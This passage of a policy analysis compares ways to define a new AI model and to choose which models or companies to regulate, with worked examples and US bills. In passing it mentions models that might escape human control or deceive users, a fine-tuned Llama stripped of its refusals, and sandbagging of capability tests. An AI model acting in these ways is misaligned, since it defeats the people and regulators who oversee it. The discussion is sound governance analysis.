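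The method they prefer reuses the four ability scores that Burden and colleagues proposed for identifying general-purpose models. The evaluator tests both versions and adds up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss:

| | Attention and search | Comprehension and expression | Conceptualisation and learning | Quantitative and logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
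| Modified | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

In this invented example, the total is 1.0, so the modified version would be a new model if the law set the limit at 0.8. Adding the differences has a practical advantage over taking only the largest one. If several adapters in a row push the same abilities in the same direction, their changes add up exactly. An official who compares the latest version with the original, and not just with the version before it, will find the whole change. This matters when a model is dozens of generations from the original.

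The other method compares answers to individual questions, because two models can have equal scores and still answer differently. It corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both versions get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would agree on about 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is 0.25/0.35, or about 0.71, where 1 means they always agree. This method can detect narrow changes, but the result depends heavily on which questions the evaluator chooses.

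Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the ability scores because general-purpose models are supposed to be good at many things. But those scores might not distinguish the version of Llama that no longer refuses dangerous requests from the original, since its abilities may not have changed. The researchers acknowledge that a model's propensities, and therefore its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of propensities but leave the details to future work. Comparing individual answers would reveal the difference only if the test included requests that the original refuses.

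The study treats the limit for each method as a policy decision and doesn't set one. Testing is also far more expensive than reading a bill, and would be a disproportionate burden on someone who had fine-tuned a small model to write short poems. The study therefore discusses cheaper proxies, such as the amount of fine-tuning, but recommends that researchers first check how well they predict changes in behaviour. According to the study, no known technique can guarantee how far a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model, and one is unlikely to appear soon. This is a problem for the one-third rule and for any law that relies on developers to foresee what adapters will do.

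### Where the model ends and the system begins

An adapter can change a product's behaviour without modifying the model. An official therefore has to know whether anyone modified the model before asking whether it is new.

Sun and colleagues reviewed 896 academic records and more than 80 policy and technical documents, and found that existing definitions often leave this boundary unclear. They would count only the trained parameters, and the architecture needed to use them, as the model. Everything else in the product belongs to the system around it. Common adaptations would fall on these sides of the line:

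| What the adapter changes or adds | Part of the model? |
|---|---|
| The original weights, by fine-tuning | Yes |
| A LoRA | Yes, because it contains trained parameters that work with the original weights |
| Standing instructions to the model | No |
| A database that the model searches for information | No |
| The setting that controls how random the output is | No |
| A safety filter | Only in some cases, depending on whether it has trained parameters |

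Duties are often divided according to who can fix a problem. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its underlying model, and lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. As Sun and colleagues observe, the data may still have been embedded in the model, and changes to the service couldn't remove it.

Safety filters are the hardest case because developers often sell a model together with its filters and call the whole package a model. Sun and colleagues would treat the filters as part of the system rather than the model, but still hold the seller to a model developer's duties. This is sensible, because otherwise a company could escape those duties by adding a filter. The distinction also matters for open models. Someone who downloads only the weights doesn't get the filters, so a safety test of the whole package reveals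 little about what that person can do.

The proposal acknowledges that it doesn't settle how much change makes a new model. Its boundary between changing a model and changing a system also doesn't show which changes are dangerous. Giving a chatbot access to a company's bank account changes only the system, yet it is riskier than using a LoRA to make the chatbot write in rhyme, which modifies the model.

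A different part of the AI Act covers changes to systems, and it doesn't measure compute. For high-risk systems, a substantial modification is one that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance with the rules or changes the system's intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) adds that repurposing a system for a high-risk area can move it into a higher tier. For example, a recruiter might write a page of instructions that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants. This takes no training compute, so the one-third rule wouldn't apply, but the new use could bring the system under the Act's high-risk rules.

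## Categories that would follow from the evidence

Most laws on advanced AI use a training compute threshold to choose which models to oversee. A threshold suits the risk of attacks that require a very capable model, but deepfakes, wrong drug doses and biased chatbots can all come from models far below it. Lawmakers could instead choose models by their capability, reach, breadth of downstream uses or field, or by the company behind them, and each criterion would produce a different list.

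### Triggers based on the model

Compute is the usual starting point because developers know it early. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) focuses on foundation models that might escape human control or help a novice make a biological weapon. Nobody can reliably predict which models will have such abilities, so the paper suggests starting with models that take a very large amount of compute to train and refining the scope later. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) would tie more requirements to compute, including risk assessments and advance government approval, and would have an international agency monitor national rules.

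Training compute has become a worse guide to capability since developers found other ways to improve models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which performs better when it has more computing power to work through a question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ operations. A developer can also run hundreds of small models as a team, and a threshold for single models doesn't measure what they can do together.

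A capability threshold, which Hobbhahn et al. and Burden et al. proposed for the EU, avoids this problem by testing the model itself. But Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings legal duties. Regulators could make the same tests mandatory, but they would then need another rule to decide which developers must run them.

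Röttger and colleagues proposed the reach threshold because small biases might add up across millions of users. A threshold for downstream breadth has no comparable advocate. The closest existing rule is the EU's presumption about models with 10,000 business users, though it is based on the number of customers rather than the range of uses. The best argument for a breadth threshold is that a fault in a widely adapted model can affect many industries at once.

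Specialised models may need their own triggers. Anderljung and colleagues leave narrow models out of their proposal and recommend more targeted rules for them. They cite an experiment in which a drug-discovery system, set to generate toxic molecules, produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the figure for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

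### Rules attached to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, on research and development of AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration.

One argument for supervising AI companies as a whole, rather than approving one model at a time, is that they resemble banks more than drug manufacturers. Regulators can approve drugs individually because a manufacturer rarely does anything that makes a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise the whole bank because its products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail. AI products can also become riskier after release, since companies keep changing them and attackers keep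 finding new ways around the safeguards.

Rules for companies can cover dangers that don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A company might also own a skilled autonomous agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. The serious risk would arise only when someone used the two together.

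This approach also makes it less important to define what counts as a new model. A company could report every few months on any dangerous abilities it has found in anything it trains or runs. It could report major decisions in between, whether it calls them updates or releases. Anthropic has proposed duties for a "covered AI company" that include naming an officer responsible for the company's safety framework.

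The main weakness is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and say they have no very good answer beyond investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. This could happen soon, because the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones and are cheap to adapt.

### Why general-purpose AI needs different tests

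Wang and colleagues are sceptical of any trigger based on a model's technical properties. They argue that regulators developed their testing and accountability methods for task-specific AI, and that neither set of methods works well for general-purpose AI.

A bank can test a model that scores loan applications by keeping some records of past borrowers out of the training data and checking how well the model predicts who repaid. The test has a clear target, the bank knows what kind of input the model will receive, and an outside auditor can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single target. Its score on exam questions is weak evidence of how well it will draft a hospital's discharge letters, and the hospital can change the result by fine-tuning the model or rewriting the prompt.

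It is also harder to hold developers of general-purpose models accountable. The developer of the loan model usually works with the bank and can foresee who might suffer from a mistake, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee most of its uses. Courts are reluctant to hold people liable for harm they couldn't foresee. In US product liability law, the supplier of a component is generally liable only if the component was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product. That rule works for a car's brakes, but once someone has fine-tuned a model, a court may be unable to separate the original component from the changes.

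Wang and colleagues therefore prefer rules about uses and consequences. They would allow technical triggers only if three conditions hold: rules about uses are impractical; the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits exceed the costs. Biological weapons might meet all three conditions. Political bias in a chatbot would probably fail the first, because officials can audit the chatbot as people use it.

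They also recommend looking for barriers outside AI. Someone who designs a virus on a computer still needs biological materials and a laboratory, so governments can screen orders for materials and license researchers. These controls could reduce the danger from ESM3 without classifying it, though a future model might find a way to make a virus from unrestricted materials.

Rules about uses can be expensive as well. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affects decisions such as hiring. Read literally, the bill might have applied to a company that used a chatbot to help write a job advertisement. Users are also poorly placed to notice if a model deceives them.

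The distinction between task-specific and general-purpose AI is more useful for choosing a test than for deciding whether a model needs one. A regulator could easily give a transcription model a clear and relevant test, such as transcribing recordings of doctors reading out prescriptions, but the EU's general-purpose category excludes such a model.

### The bills before Congress

By December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

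The FRONTIER Act combines compute with the size of the company, at least in the version from July. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, each of which adds to the duties of the one before:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious safety incidents |
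| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly audit |
| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Give a licensed outside organisation continuing access to assess the company's safety measures |

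A company could spend $50 billion on AI and fall outside every tier if none of its models passed 10²⁶ operations. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lets the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the regulator couldn't respond to a small but dangerous model, such as a more advanced o1-mini. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues say the new version is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards.

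Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would regulate at the level of the model, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced one.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is closer to company regulation. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require people to oversee the research. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the bill as a minimum that states could exceed.

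An older Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a plain compute threshold. Developers above the threshold would have to submit their models to an Energy Department testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. All of these proposals target the most powerful AI, so a chatbot that is popular but less powerful would probably fall outside them.

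### Five models and six triggers

The triggers can be compared using five models that could each do a different kind of harm. Earlier sections discussed the training compute of two of them. The largest version of ESM3 took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Mythos Preview probably took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, since Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, an earlier Anthropic model, is above that.

The developers of the original Stable Diffusion reported using 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. Each chip can do at most 312 trillion operations a second, and training typically achieves about 30% of that, so the total was about 5 × 10²² FLOP.

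The transcription model is OpenAI's Whisper large-v3, which has 1.55 billion weights. OpenAI trained it on five million hours of audio, going through the data twice. Whisper divides each second of audio into 50 pieces, so it processed 1.8 trillion pieces during training. Assuming six operations per weight per piece gives an estimate of 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, which is probably too high because only part of the model handles the audio.

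The middling chatbot is hypothetical, with 30 billion weights trained on ten trillion tokens. It has 30 million monthly users, and its developer spends $300 million a year on research and offers it only through its own app. The thresholds for reach and breadth are also hypothetical, because nobody has set any.

| Trigger | Mythos Preview | Stable Diffusion | ESM3 (largest version) | Whisper large-v3 | Middling chatbot |
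|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute: more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Probably | No | No | No | No |
| Capability: close to the best general models | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Reach: ten million monthly users | No | Unclear | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Breadth: adapted products in ten sectors | No | Probably | No | Probably | No |
| Specialised: more than 10²³ FLOP, mainly on biological sequences | No | No | Yes | No | No |
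| Company: over $1 billion a year on general AI research | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

Raising the compute threshold to 10²⁶ would not change the table. The compute and capability criteria both select only Mythos Preview, so a regulator would gain little from using both for these five models.

Some of the other results are right for the wrong reason. The company trigger covers Whisper only because OpenAI also builds frontier models, and it would cover the middling chatbot if Google owned it. The biology trigger covers the filtered version of ESM3 but not the small version that anyone can download. The breadth trigger probably covers Stable Diffusion, but a test of repurposability would address the danger of deepfakes more directly.

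The reach of Stable Diffusion and Whisper is unclear because hosts' counts would miss people who run Stable Diffusion at home and patients whose appointments are recorded by an app that uses Whisper.

### Matching duties to reasons

A developer's duties should fit the reason for overseeing its model. If the reason is the model's capability, most of the work has to come before release. The developer of Mythos Preview should test whether the model can carry out a serious attack, and protect the weights from theft. Monitoring helps later, but by then someone may have stolen a copy of the weights, which nobody can recall.

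If the reason for regulating a model is its breadth, adapters need to know about the model they are building on. Whisper's developer could document which accents and drug names the model often gets wrong, and warn adapters when someone finds a new fault. For an open model, the warning would have to go through the sites that host it, because the developer doesn't know who has downloaded it.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) offers a principle for dividing this work: each organisation should take on the tasks for which it has much better information or ability than others in the chain. Leaving everything to adapters could backfire, as the game between developers and adapters showed.

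If a chatbot of middling capability is regulated because 30 million people use it, the most useful duties apply after release. Tests before release can't show what all those people will ask, and an update may introduce a new bias. Auditors could ask the chatbot the same questions every few months while changing the user's apparent sex, nationality or politics, and compare the answers. The developer could monitor complaints and look for signs that some users are becoming dependent on the chatbot.

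Specialists should test models that are regulated for a specialised capability. For ESM3, these would be biologists, and its developer could also check who requests access to the most capable version.

A single set of duties would fit these models badly. Elaborate protection for the middling chatbot's weights would achieve little if anyone can download a better model. Auditing Mythos Preview for political bias would be a poor use of time while its only users are a couple of hundred security teams. Tests of hacking ability would not measure the danger from ESM3. If lawmakers imposed only the duties that make sense for every model, they might require little more than paperwork.

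### The case for a single category

A single category still has advantages. A developer can find out once whether the law applies and then plan for it. With several triggers, a model might cross the reach threshold in March, cross the breadth threshold in June, and leave the capability tier in September because better models have come out. Each change could lead to a dispute about measurement.

Regulators also have few people who can settle such disputes. If an agency had 60 technical staff and each dispute took two of them a month, 30 disputes would occupy all of them for that month, leaving nobody to test models or investigate accidents. A simple rule that misses some models may protect the public better than a precise one that staff don't have time to enforce.

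A single category could still carry different duties for different developers. Every developer in it could have to register and name a contact, and the regulator could add testing, notices to adapters or bias audits where there is a reason for them. This would keep a single entry rule but lose some of the simplicity, because officials would still have to measure reach and breadth. It would also leave out Whisper and ESM3 unless lawmakers widened the entry rule.

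### Gaming and the cost to small developers

Companies respond to technical triggers by changing the technology. Wang and colleagues note that when the EU restricted crops made with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be just as risky.

An AI developer could stay below a compute threshold by training a smaller model and running it longer on each answer. It could also dispute which compute counts toward the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, or the compute an older model used to discover a more efficient design for the new one. If US states answered differently, the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

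Compute thresholds cost small developers almost nothing at first, but they cover more of these developers as chips improve. At the prices used earlier, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $21 million. If the price per operation halved every two years, it would cost about $5 million after four years, and many more companies would cross the threshold. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have addressed this by also setting a minimum training cost of $100 million.

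The July text of the FRONTIER Act counts both the original training and later fine-tuning towards a model's total operations. Someone who spent $5 fine-tuning an open model already above 10²⁶ operations might therefore count as a frontier developer and have to publish a report on the fine-tuned model. The penalties run up to $1 million a day for each violation.

Capability tests create an incentive to sandbag, so the regulator would need to supervise them. Basic tests are affordable, since six benchmarks at the $1,000 limit that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested would cost $6,000. Expert tests for hacking or weapons capabilities cost far more, and a small company should have to pay for them only if the basic tests give cause for concern.

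A developer would find it hard to hide a model's reach if hosts report it, but could split its users among several nearly identical models to stay below the threshold. Most small developers would never cross the threshold, but a start-up with ten employees could if its app suddenly became popular, and it would then need time to arrange its first audit.

Breadth is the easiest trigger to manipulate. Adapters can lower a model's measured breadth by leaving out its name when they upload a new version. A competitor could raise it by uploading 1,000 useless LoRAs of the model, each labelled for a different use, for a few thousand dollars. Breadth could also be the harshest trigger for small developers. A university that gives a model away has no control over how many people adapt it and may earn nothing when they do.

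A developer could avoid the biology trigger by adding enough ordinary text to the training data that biological sequences were no longer its main component. Many developers of biological models are universities or small companies, so complying with even a modest duty could take up a large share of their budgets.

Under a company trigger, a large developer might divide its research among subsidiaries to avoid regulation. The July FRONTIER Act prevents this by counting affiliates together, and banking law has similar rules. Small developers would have no obligations under this trigger, including any that had built something dangerous.
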